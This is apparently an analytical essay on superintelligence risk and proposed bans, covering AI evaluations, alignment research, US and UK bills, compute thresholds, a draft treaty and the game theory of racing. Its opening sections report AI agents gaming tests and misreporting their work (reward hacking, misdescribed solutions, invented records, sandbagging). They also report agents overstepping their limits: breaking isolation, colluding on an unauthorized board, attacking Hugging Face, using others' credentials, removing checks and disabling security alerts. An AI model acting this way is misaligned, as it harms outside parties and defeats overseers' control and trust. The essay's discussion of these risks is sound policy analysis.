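The AI Security Institute's first report on trends in frontier AI, published in December 2025, found early signs of abilities linked to autonomy. But Greenberg, writing for the technology site Digit, reports that no model showed harmful or spontaneous behavior in the Institute's tests. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* cautioned that controlled tests were not a prediction or assessment of real-world risk. Within eight months, a test had itself caused real damage, which justified the caution.

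During an evaluation of hacking skills in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR, which investigated the agents' behavior, reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

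People who expect catastrophe see the incident as an early failure of control. The isolation did not hold, hundreds of copies cooperated without permission, and they harmed an outside company in pursuit of a score. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI discovered that its own agents were probably responsible. Less worried observers can point out that the agents did not try to take over anything beyond what seemed useful for the test, and that investigators reconstructed their actions in enough detail to learn from them. Both descriptions are accurate, but the two groups disagree about whether more capable agents would have a similarly narrow aim and leave a similarly clear trail.

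An Anthropic experiment suggests where such behavior may come from. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Richard Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of them flawed or impossible. The model readily cheated on graded tasks, including a simulation of the conditions before the Hugging Face attack. But it refused ordinary users' requests for help with terrorism and was no worse than the normal model at anything unrelated to grading. The bad behavior spread further only when the model had reason to think that someone was grading it.

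That fault looks correctable, since a developer can remove bad tasks from training. A more alarming result came from a 2025 experiment in which Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code. The model began giving dangerous advice and praising Hitler in conversations unrelated to programming. The effects of bad training spread far beyond the trained task here, though they had stayed mostly within it in the other experiment. Researchers can study both results afterward, but until they can predict which will occur, they have little basis for predicting how a superintelligence's training would generalize.

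OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that it did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. The testing succeeded in keeping a bad model from being released, but the training had failed, and one of the world's most experienced developers learned this only after building the model. If a system could resist or deceive its testers, discovering the fault at that stage might be too late.

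Other failures were more ordinary. Infobae reports that a user told one of OpenAI's agents not to send messages on Slack, an office chat service, and the agent disabled security alerts because it interpreted the instruction as covering them. OpenAI's auditing agents found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked them, or invented records without telling the user. People do these things too, and companies employ auditors partly for that reason. The comparison is reassuring only as long as the auditors are at least as good at finding misconduct as the models are at hiding it.

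### The AI Security Institute's letter

On November 29, 2026, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the directors of the AI Security Institute, wrote to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, about AI that helps build better AI. Their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) draws on three years of research into frontier models and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent organizations. They write that present safety techniques have significant limitations and that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate" for substantially more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. According to HeadTopics' *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern*, they also say they know of no method that fully ensures models act as their developers intend.

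They are particularly concerned that people may not be able to check all the work AI now does. The average OpenAI researcher directs AI agents that complete the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. If agents produce more code and experiments than people can review, companies will have to use other AI systems to review them. Errors that these systems miss could then pass unnoticed from one generation of models to the next, which would undermine the small-steps approach.

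de Zoete and Burnikell do not claim to know that this will happen. They describe themselves as "highly uncertain", and note that shortages of computing power or training data could slow progress, as could AI's inability to interpret ambiguous results. Many of their figures are also developers' own estimates.

A lack of evidence that techniques will work does not show that they will fail, so the letter's importance depends on who has the burden of proof. If developers may proceed until someone shows that they are creating an unacceptable danger, the letter gives no one the power to stop them. If they must first show that a much more capable system will be safe, as Russell proposes, the letter means that the British government's own specialists have not seen evidence that would meet that requirement.

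The Institute might see more if companies had to cooperate. In September, Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) described reports that neither company would give the Institute new models to test. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists gaps in British policy, including the lack of legal powers to obtain access. Companies also use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. The United States has even less capacity to check models. Its equivalent institute receives about $10 million a year, an eighth of the British budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

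### Evidence of progress

Alignment research has also made progress in the same period. In an August 2026 study, automated researchers (AI systems that carry out research themselves) mitigated all ten of the alignment failures they were given. If such results hold up, safety work could speed up along with capability work and would not necessarily fall behind it. But mitigation can leave part of a failure in place, and all ten failures had already been identified. The failures that would matter most in a superintelligence may be ones that nobody has thought to look for.

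Independent tests by the start-up Gray Swan also show improvement in reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the scoring to get a high score without doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that the two companies' models took the first seven places. GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to the version OpenAI had shelved, did best, with reward hacking in 0.8% of cases across 25 scenarios. The rates for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash were 50.9% and 62.8%. Developers evidently can reduce this fault a great deal, but some have not, which is a stronger argument for a common standard than for trusting the whole industry.

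A low rate of cheating on tests need not mean that a model has become more honest in general. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and at first thought the company might have solved the simplest kind of reward hacking, but then found cases in which the model had misdescribed its own solutions. In one test environment, it took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions included a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice spent a couple of days on this work and calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 also seemed to lie, overclaim and exploit weak scoring about as much as Anthropic's Opus 5.5.

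Developers mostly rate the danger from present models as low. Early in 2026 Anthropic judged the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 to be very low but not negligible. Anthropic has an interest in finding its own product safe, though it has also published reasons to doubt its evidence. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that, according to the company's 2026 Risk Report, models may recognize tests more often than researchers can detect, and may "sandbag", or deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. Anthropic therefore intends to maintain other lines of argument as well.

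At least 12 companies had published safety frameworks by November 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The frameworks describe tests and safeguards developers intend to use. They show that companies take the problem more seriously than before, but they are not evidence that the safeguards work.

Optimists see these repairs as normal engineering, in which faults appear, someone learns to measure them, and later versions have fewer. Pessimists can accept that every repair worked and still doubt that the next one will, because all of them were made to systems that people could study, retrain and withdraw at leisure. The two sides disagree about whether a superintelligence would be a harder case of the same problem or a different problem, and more repairs to present models will not settle that by themselves.

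### What would settle it

Turing Post asks people who put the chance of extinction above 10% how they reached that number and what evidence would change it. It is a fair question, and developers who expect their methods to keep working should answer it too. The best way for both sides to do so is to make predictions about the next, more capable model before anyone has trained it:

1. The developer and its critics each predict how often the model will misbehave in specified ways, both in tests and in real use.
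2. An independent body keeps the predictions and writes tests that neither side has seen.
3. Evaluators test the model, then compare the results with how it behaves in monitored use.
4. They publish everything, including the predictions that failed.

Suppose the developer predicts that the model will exceed its permissions in 1% to 3% of long tasks, and the critics predict 10% to 20%. A result of 2% would be evidence that the developer understands its training methods, while 15% would be evidence that it doesn't. That would be true even if the developer could reduce the rate afterward, because it would be fixing a problem it had failed to predict. OpenAI's method of replaying old conversations could already produce some predictions of this kind.

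Good results would not reassure some pessimists, who expect a misaligned model to behave well until humans can no longer stop it. Researchers can test part of that claim by deliberately giving a model a hidden aim and asking people who don't know the aim to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tried this with four teams, and three succeeded. The fourth had no access to the model's weights or training data, which is an argument for giving outside evaluators that access. Pessimists should become less worried if teams with full access keep finding hidden aims as models become more capable. If the teams' success rate falls with each generation of models, good behavior will become weaker evidence that a model is aligned.

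Even a perfect record of predictions would not be enough by itself. If nothing is known beforehand about how reliable a method is, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of failure after ten straight successes at about 8%. Reducing that to 1% would take 98 straight successes, far more generations of AI than anyone expects to have. The developer would also need a theory that explains why its predictions came true and why that explanation should still hold for a much more capable system. Fermi, for example, could trust his next measurement because his equations had accounted for all the previous ones.

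Failed predictions would be more conclusive than successful ones. If developers with full access to their own models repeatedly failed to predict how the next one would behave, they could hardly claim to know how a superintelligence would behave.

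## Whether a ban could be defined, checked and kept

People who put the burden of proof on developers will want a ban to start soon if nobody can yet show that superintelligence would be safe. The ban would need a definition that works before any superintelligence exists. Inspectors would have to be able to catch violators, and governments would have to keep preferring the ban to a race. In September 2026, legislators in the United States and Britain each introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, and the two bills define it very differently.

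### The American and British definitions

The outline of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Sanders and Casar published early that month, defined superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. AGI roughly matches human performance across most tasks, so this definition would have permanently banned AGI too. It also covered any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level.

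The bill Sanders and Casar introduced on September 23 sets a higher threshold. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints their announcement, in which a system counts if it exceeds human performance across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the federal government. This is still well below Bostrom's definition, which requires a system to greatly outperform people at virtually everything. "Most domains" also depends on how a regulator divides up human abilities. A model that beats people on 12 of 20 tests would no longer beat them on most if the regulator added ten tests of practical skill that the model failed, since its score would then be 12 of 30.

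The part about disempowering humanity avoids this problem because it concerns the danger itself. But nobody can safely test whether a system could overthrow a government, so a regulator would have to infer this from lesser abilities. People who disagree about the risk of catastrophe would probably disagree about that inference too.

Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the British bill, which Miotti's group ControlAI had drafted. ControlAI's own draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines a system as superintelligent if it can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it is able to defeat, evade or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition makes no comparison with human intelligence.

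Under this definition, a system that designed medicines better than any chemist would be legal as long as it posed no such threat. But the definition makes a system's legal status depend on how competent the authorities are. A model that could cripple the police by breaking into their computers might become legal once they had fixed their software. The definition also doesn't require a system to act on its own, so a very powerful hacking program directed by a criminal could arguably meet it, even if the program was useless for anything else. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, which sets out another proposal Sobel supports, is closer to the usual meaning. It covers systems that can "autonomously compromise national security", escape human oversight and upset international stability.

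### Banning the steps before superintelligence

A law that applied only to finished superintelligence might take effect too late, so both bills also cover precursors, meaning abilities that suggest a system is getting close. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the American bill would ban systems with certain precursors, including the abilities to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify their own functions. Models already on sale can deceive people, so a literal ban on that ability would cover products that millions of people use. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for, which would be a much milder rule than banning systems capable of it.

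The British draft covers resources, skills and "accelerants". Computing power is the first resource on the list, and large suppliers would have to record who uses it and for what. The skills are breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology, all without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to filter their training data and avoid rewarding these skills. Deliberately improving any of these skills counts as facilitating superintelligence, and good intentions are no defense. A security company could therefore commit a crime by training an AI agent to find holes in its clients' networks before criminals do.

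Pursuing automated AI research, the first accelerant, would also be a crime. The offense applies to AI that sets or materially influences research goals or methods without a person's approval before each important stage. Companies could still use AI assistants if their staff approved each of these stages. But that approval may become a formality when one researcher's agents complete nearly six days' worth of work every day.

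The proposed penalties are severe in both countries. The American bill provides for up to 20 years in prison and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office compares the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. ControlAI proposes up to life imprisonment, and fines for companies of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. A company with revenue of $65 billion could therefore owe $6.5 billion. A court would also normally have to order the model destroyed.

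Neither law could do much alone. The British one would apply only if a substantial part of the work took place in the United Kingdom. Google DeepMind, based in London, would probably be the most affected company, and it could move the work abroad. The British draft therefore requires the home secretary to seek a worldwide ban and to convene ministers from several countries twice a year. The American bill would similarly direct the State Department and a new Department of Artificial Intelligence to pursue international agreements.

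Neither bill is likely to pass. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reports that the British government would not support Sobel's bill but was exploring narrower measures on national security. Ordinary members of Parliament rarely get such bills passed, because the Commons gives them little time. The Commons listed the second reading of Sobel's bill, normally the first debate on a bill's general aims, for November 13, 2026. The American bill is unlikely to pass Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again.

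### The compute threshold

A model's abilities are hard to measure before it exists, but its developer can estimate how much computing its training will take. Legislators therefore often set a compute threshold, counted in arithmetic operations, or FLOP. According to Stan, the American bill would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The pause would last until the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter. The pause has no fixed end date, so the Senate could prolong it without voting for it by refusing to confirm the department's leaders.

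Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the threshold of 10²⁵, although it is far behind today's best models. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the threshold by mid-2025. The European Union's AI Act uses the same number, but only to identify models whose developers have extra duties. According to Congress Docket, a site that tracks legislation, an earlier Senate bill set a threshold ten times as high, at 10²⁶, and allowed it to be replaced later with another definition if Congress approved.

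A fixed threshold also gets weaker as algorithms improve. Suppose a model now takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, which is 50 times the American threshold, and algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient each year. The operations needed would fall below the threshold after log 50 ÷ log 3, or about 3.6 years, and anyone could then train the model without breaking the rule. The threshold, which is already too strict for some of today's models, may therefore soon be too lenient for dangerous ones.

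A regulator could lower the threshold by two-thirds every year to keep up, but the law would then apply to more and more universities and small companies. Even a lower threshold would miss some improvements, because a model can get better results by using more compute on each question after training, and a small model can learn from a large one's answers with little compute. It is sensible to use compute to choose which projects to inspect first, but not to use it in place of inspection.

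### A draft treaty

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published the most detailed plan for an international ban in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty, intended to show what the prohibition in the Statement on Superintelligence could look like in practice. The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council. They would bring in other countries with benefits such as security guarantees and access to permitted AI, or with sanctions if necessary.

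The treaty would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. People could keep using existing AI, but developers could no longer train models with as much computation as several widely available ones required.

| Operations used in training | What the number refers to |
|---|---|
| 10²² | Approval and monitoring begin under the draft treaty |
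| 10²⁴ | The draft treaty's ban on training begins |
| 4 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 |
| 5 × 10²⁴ | gpt-oss-120B, a model whose weights OpenAI published |
| 10²⁵ | The pause in the American bill begins |
| 2 × 10²⁵ | GPT-4 |

Scher and colleagues chose such low limits because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and setting them too high could be disastrous. The council could change the limits later.

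To check a ban, governments would first use sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, intelligence and whistleblowers to find the AI chips that already exist, and would track new ones from the factory. Tracking new chips is relatively easy because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most advanced AI chips. Finding existing ones is harder. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024.

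No one could then keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inside these facilities, inspectors would check whether the chips were training new models or only running existing ones. They would need continual physical access at first, but the treaty's members would develop tamper-resistant devices on the chips to do some of the checking. Training and running a model can be hard to tell apart, because reinforcement learning spends much of its computing on having a model produce answers, which looks a lot like ordinary use on the chip.

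If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, sixteen chips would reach 10²² operations in about a week, so anyone with a legal cluster could break the monitoring rule unnoticed. Reaching 10²⁴ would take sixteen chips two years, but 1,000 hidden chips, which would cost about $30 million, could do it in 12 days. Those 1,000 chips would still need 16 years for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about the scale of the largest known runs of 2025. Finishing that run in two months would take about 100,000 chips and as much electricity as a small city. Inspectors would therefore probably notice an attempt to train a model at the largest scale, though they might well miss a modest violation.

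Better algorithms would shrink this margin. If they became three times as efficient each year, a model that now takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations would fall below the treaty's ban threshold in less than six years. If efficiency improved by only 30% a year, this would take almost 24 years. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research on AI algorithms, and research that would make the treaty harder to check. Inspectors would interview scientists and rely on whistleblowers to detect violations.

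The research restrictions are the weakest part of the plan. A few people can come up with a good idea without any chips, and could test some ideas on a cluster small enough to be legal. Governments have had trouble suppressing ideas before. American law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret even if a private citizen works it out. In 1979 the government sued a magazine, *The Progressive*, to stop it from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case after another publication printed similar information. The threat of prosecution could still deter large companies from openly employing hundreds of people on forbidden research, which would slow progress considerably.

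Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would give up useful AI abilities, end the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, expose some secrets to inspectors, and create some opportunities for authoritarian rule. They expect it to last for decades if necessary. They also concede that the political will for it does not exist and that, although it could work today, advances in AI could make it ineffective. They accept all this because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction intolerable. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1% could reasonably reject the treaty because of the same drawbacks.

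### When a state is better off racing

Inspections cannot stop a powerful country from breaking a treaty if it wants to. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman used game theory to study this temptation. In their model, each team decides how much care to take, and care slows it down. The fastest team builds the AI, and the less care it took, the more likely a disaster is. They found that more teams, or more hostility between them, can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill in winning the race.

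Two states deciding whether to race at all face a similar choice. Suppose the winner gains 10 points and the loser loses 10 if superintelligence is built safely, both lose 100 in a catastrophe, and both get zero if neither builds it. If both race, each is equally likely to win, and their haste adds five percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. These values are invented to show how the best choice depends on the risk.

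| First state | Second state | First state's result if a lone racer runs a 5% risk | First state's result if a lone racer runs a 15% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrains itself | Restrains itself | 0 | 0 |
| Races | Restrains itself | 4.5 | −6.5 |
| Restrains itself | Races | −14.5 | −23.5 |
| Races | Races | −10 | −20 |

For example, a state that races alone at a 5% risk can expect 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 points. Racing is then better whatever the other state does, since it gives 4.5 rather than 0 if the other holds back, and −10 rather than −14.5 if the other races. The result is again a prisoner's dilemma, in which both states race and get −10, although both would get 0 if neither raced.

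At a 15% risk, a state does best by copying its rival. It would lose by racing alone, but it does slightly better by racing if its rival already is. Restraint can then last without punishment, as long as each state is fairly confident that the other will hold back. With these values, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than about a 35% chance that its rival will too. The game changes from one kind to the other at a risk of about 9%.

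Even imperfect inspections help in both cases. Suppose the risk is 5% and a state considers cheating on a treaty. If the other state notices in time, it races too, and the cheating state gets −10 instead of 4.5. Cheating is therefore not worthwhile if the chance of getting caught is above about 31%. Inspectors can miss most small violations and still deter a large one, provided the other state would respond.

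The two governments' beliefs about the risk matter more than the actual risk. If American leaders believe it is 5% and Chinese leaders believe it is 15%, the Americans will want to race, and the Chinese will then race too, despite their greater fear. Shared evidence about the danger could therefore help a treaty as much as better inspections would. But in the 2013 model, teams can become more reckless when they know more about one another's progress, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to cut corners. Inspectors should therefore report whether each country is complying, but reveal as little as they can about how advanced its technology is.

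A country could also pause alone, but it would not gain much time. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up around six months into an American pause. If both countries paused without worldwide enforcement, someone else might catch up in a couple of years. Casar acknowledged to reporters that some people, including some in the industry, object for this reason to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement, Roll Call reports.

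### Deterrence by sabotage

If states won't sign a treaty, they might still hold one another back by threats. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's superintelligence work, proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival close to dominating the world with AI would sabotage the project, first by secret cyberattacks on the training run and, if those failed, perhaps by bombing the data centers. Each state would expect this response and so would not try to dominate the world with AI.

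In terms of the table, the threat of sabotage reduces the gain from racing alone. It doesn't require states to trust each other or agree on a definition of superintelligence, and it could deter a state that had refused to sign any agreement. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want states to keep AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, which would require some of the same tracking as the treaty.

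The comparison with nuclear deterrence is loose. Everyone can tell when a nuclear attack has happened. With AI, a state would have to judge from outside how near a rival was to superintelligence, and the final improvement might come from better software in a data center that looked the same as before. The state could strike too late to stop the rival, or so early that it risked a war over an ordinary commercial model. Developers could also protect their work by spreading it over many sites or keeping copies of their weights elsewhere. The threat of sabotage would be more credible if states agreed on a limit and some inspections, but that agreement would already be much of a treaty.

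### Washington and Beijing

US President Donald Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and that the United States was far ahead of China and would stay there, according to Roll Call. A government that believes this values winning very highly. If the winner's prize in the table rose from 10 points to 50, and the loser's penalty rose equally, racing alone would be worthwhile at any risk below about a third.

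China's government has spoken more favorably of international rules. In 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and an official framework on AI safety listed loss of control among the dangers. But it also has a national plan to spread AI throughout the economy, and it has not endorsed a ban on superintelligence. Its proposals would give it more influence over the rules, so other countries have reason to examine the proposals carefully, but not to dismiss them.

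The United States and China can agree on narrow matters. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. After Xi visited Donald Trump in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on superintelligence, as Axios reported. Neither step limits what either country may build. But officials used to exchanging incident reports could more easily discuss inspections, which the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna urged both leaders to consider.

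### Nuclear weapons, germ weapons and cloning

In 1963 John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is part of the reason, as are alliances that made it safer for countries such as Japan to go without them. The treaty shows that governments can limit a technology of enormous military value for decades when inspectors can monitor a scarce material it requires. Advanced chips are also scarce, though they have far more civilian uses than enriched uranium.

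The treaty also shows what can go wrong. Inspectors visited Iraq regularly but missed much of its secret weapons program until after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, and other countries failed to stop it in those three years. A country that left an AI treaty could expel the inspectors from data centers full of working chips and begin training the same day, and the other members might have only months to respond. The world has survived nine nuclear powers, but even one country building superintelligence could be fatal if the system escaped control.

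The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, has no system of inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history, employing tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and a Russian president did not admit the truth until 1992. American intelligence suspected a violation but could not prove it. This is the most worrying precedent for a ban on superintelligence, because a research program leaves fewer traces than a missile and tens of thousands of people kept the secret fairly well. But unlike the Soviet laboratories, a large AI project would need a huge supply of electricity and chips.

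Human cloning is a more encouraging example of restraint without much checking. After the cloning of Dolly the sheep was announced in 1997, many countries banned the cloning of human babies, and no one is known to have cloned one. Countries also tried to negotiate a worldwide treaty at the United Nations, but they could not agree on whether it should forbid cloning embryos for medical research, and in 2005 they settled for a non-binding declaration. A similar dispute could easily arise over AI that is useful for medicine but close to the forbidden kind. The national bans have held partly because cloning a baby is dangerous, widely repugnant and not very profitable. Building superintelligence might be dangerous too, but investors are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI because they expect it to be extremely profitable.

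These cases suggest that a ban on superintelligence would need inspections, an early start and some way to reduce the gain from breaking it. The nuclear treaty offers countries help with civilian reactors in return for giving up weapons, and an AI treaty could similarly offer access to permitted models. That access would be worth less to a country that believed it could soon build something much better.

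### The power to enforce

Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025, objects that a ban could produce the tyranny that many people fear from superintelligence. He argues that someone would have to build a superintelligence to find out whether it was safe, so a ban that lasts until scientists are satisfied would have to let an officially approved institution build one. Governments would control that institution and might be the only ones with the world's most powerful technology. Others fear how a ban would be enforced, because an authority that can find every large group of chips, inspect the software running on them and question researchers about their ideas could also use those powers against political opponents.

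The British draft shows how broad such powers could be. The home secretary could order a developer to stop an activity for up to six months, even if it had broken no law. The order could be renewed repeatedly while the risk remained, but the home secretary would have to give Parliament reasons each time. Inspectors could test a company's models without letting it record the tests or keep the detailed results. Secrecy makes sense because a developer that knew the tests could train its models to pass them, but it also makes a mistaken or malicious finding harder to challenge. Many of the regulations would take effect unless Parliament objected.

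Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty creates some risk of authoritarian rule, but they think the present course creates more, because a single company or government that controlled a superintelligence would be far more powerful than any chip inspector. This is a good reply if the alternative to the treaty is a race that someone will win soon, but it is less convincing if AI develops slowly and many companies have similar models. Nobody would then gain overwhelming power, and the enforcement agency might be the greater danger.

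Legislators can reduce the danger without giving up enforcement. Courts could review orders to stop work, inspectors from rival countries could check one another, and surveillance powers could expire unless a legislature renewed them. Inspecting data centers also intrudes less on ordinary people than monitoring their computers. This advantage would disappear if better algorithms let someone build superintelligence on a few consumer machines, since enforcing a ban would then mean searching homes. The current British draft does not allow inspectors to enter premises used mainly as homes.

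Ball's argument depends largely on who is exempt from the ban. If an approved laboratory may continue while everyone else must stop, the ban creates the monopoly he fears. If nobody may build superintelligence, governments gain power over data centers but don't get superintelligence. ControlAI's draft takes the second approach, because its main prohibitions also bind the Crown, which in British law includes government departments and the armed forces. The difficulty would come when scientists thought they knew how to build superintelligence safely and someone had to try. A treaty could require several rival governments to approve the attempt and let each stop it, but they would still have to agree on who controlled the result.
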